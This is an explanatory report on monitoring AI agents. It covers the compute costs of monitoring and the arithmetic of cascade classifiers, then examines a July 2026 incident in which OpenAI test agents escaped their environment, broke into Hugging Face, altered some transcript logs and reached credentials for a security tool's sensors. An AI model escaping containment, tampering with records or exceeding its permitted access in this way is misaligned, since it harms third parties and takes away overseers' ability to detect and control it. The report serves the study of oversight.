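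To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. But it published neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and the model did not necessarily misbehave the same way in each replay. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

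OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. As described at the start, this could mean that none occurred or that the monitor missed it, although the replays provide some evidence that the monitor would have reacted. The company was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which could also change how much it misses.

Research offers little help in judging how long such results stay valid. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern. They put 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time, which includes the effects of updates and changing workflows. These counts don't measure the quality of the work.

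Long sequences take a lot of compute to monitor. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. If the monitor rereads the whole record after every step, it reads about 500 million tokens to check an agent that produced one million. Checking after every 50 steps reduces this to 10.5 million, but the agent may take 50 more steps before the monitor notices a problem. Operators can avoid some of the computation by storing the results of earlier reading, but they still need a separate check before each payment or email.

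### Cascades

A cascade saves most of this cost by using a cheap check to decide what an expensive one examines. For example, a probe could score every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a second model. If the second model raises the final alarm, then

share of harmful cases caught = share the probe flags × share of those that the second model catches

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the cascade can never catch more harmful exchanges than the probe does. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. The probe flags 90 of them, along with 5 percent of the harmless exchanges, about 50,000. The second model catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. The table also shows the result of lowering the probe's threshold.

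| | Strict probe | Loose probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges that the probe flags | 90 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Harmless exchanges that the probe flags | 5% | 20% |
| Exchanges that the second model reads | About 50,000 | About 200,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 85 or 86 | 94 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |
| Harmful exchanges caught by a perfect second model | 90 | 99 |

With the strict probe, the second model reads only about 5 percent of the traffic. Replacing the second model with a perfect one would catch four or five more harmful exchanges, while loosening the probe catches eight or nine more. Designers should therefore usually set the lightweight check to flag too much. Its false alarms mostly add computing time, because the second model dismisses nearly all of them.

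The probe's misses are also hard to find, because the second model never receives them. The operator could send the second model a random 0.1 percent of the exchanges that the probe did not flag. If the probe missed ten harmful exchanges in a million each day, that sample would include a miss about once every 100 days. The operator could estimate the miss rate much sooner by inserting known harmful examples, if they resemble the real ones.

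*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade from Anthropic in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computation. The system also combines probes with separate classifiers and evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. It used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues also found that pairing probes with a language model gave the best accuracy while using little computation.

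### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in a summary that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". To measure their full ability, the company had run them without the classifiers and automatic reviewer it uses in its products. The incident therefore tested the remaining monitors and the people who received their alarms.

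Most of the evidence was on record. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records but did not at first know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

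The records were not entirely reliable, since METR found altered entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. As far as it could tell, all of them were small-scale tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two organizations may be describing different logs, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

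It took much longer to recognize the problem than to record it. An OpenAI team had noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents in training as early as late May. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
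| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know of it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual requests on OpenAI's systems | Staff traced them to the evaluation and began to shut it down |
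| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach |

OpenAI therefore recognised its part in the breach nine days after the breach began and 23 days after the June alert. Separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the breach, triggered the alert of 19 July. Without that activity, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

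The June alert was correct, but it probably gave staff little evidence that something was wrong, because network scanning is normal in a hacking test whether or not the agents are staying within bounds. The 5 July alert resembled a liveness check, because heavy traffic from the agents had made a service unavailable. Quieter agents might not have triggered it. Staff then repaired the damage, but the incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

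The security tool was not fully independent of the systems it monitored either. Less than three hours after its alert on 19 July, the agents could read a store of secrets that included credentials for the tool's sensors.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards that it had switched off. Its production classifiers would have flagged the models' output in the evaluation as unsafe. But a classifier that detects hacking should flag any hacking test, including one that stays within bounds, so it could have prevented the breach only by blocking the whole evaluation. The result for the automatic reviewer is more informative. This second model, which checks tool calls that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The company calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false-alarm rate.

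METR's investigation also shows that it is hard to rely on one model to read another's record. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. This work used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated analyses and other experiments. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR could not rule out that its agents had deliberately misled it, but believes it could not have done the investigation in the time available without them.

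### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on internal use of coding models, not on research tests. In its August report, the company said it was extending the monitoring and aimed to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems.

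The August plan also changes what happens after an alarm:

- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and page them at any hour in the most severe cases.
- Staff who receive a page can end the experiment themselves.
- If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds soon.

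The third rule reverses the default of 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue. But the two 30-minute periods could still add up to an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials were circulating among the agents only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of its internal data. The monitoring therefore has to detect earlier steps, before the agents reach another company's systems.

OpenAI says in the August report that its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often described their intentions openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made this claim, and METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked. A stronger test would run the monitor on incidents its designers had not seen, and on many ordinary evaluation runs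 to count false alarms. People would also have had to act on the page. The alert of 5 July came six days before the breach but did not prompt enough action.

As part of the plan, OpenAI is adding tripwires and automatic probing to check regularly whether its controls work. It is also adding tools that let staff stop all evaluations of a given type at once.

Monitoring may become less informative as models change. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September, had become harder to monitor. Detection rates measured on earlier models may therefore overstate how well the same monitor works on Astra. In September, OpenAI also called for safety cases that cover monitoring. To support one, a developer would have to publish how many failures of each kind its monitors miss, how many false alarms they raise, and how often staff respond in time.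 OpenAI's July and August accounts leave out these figures.
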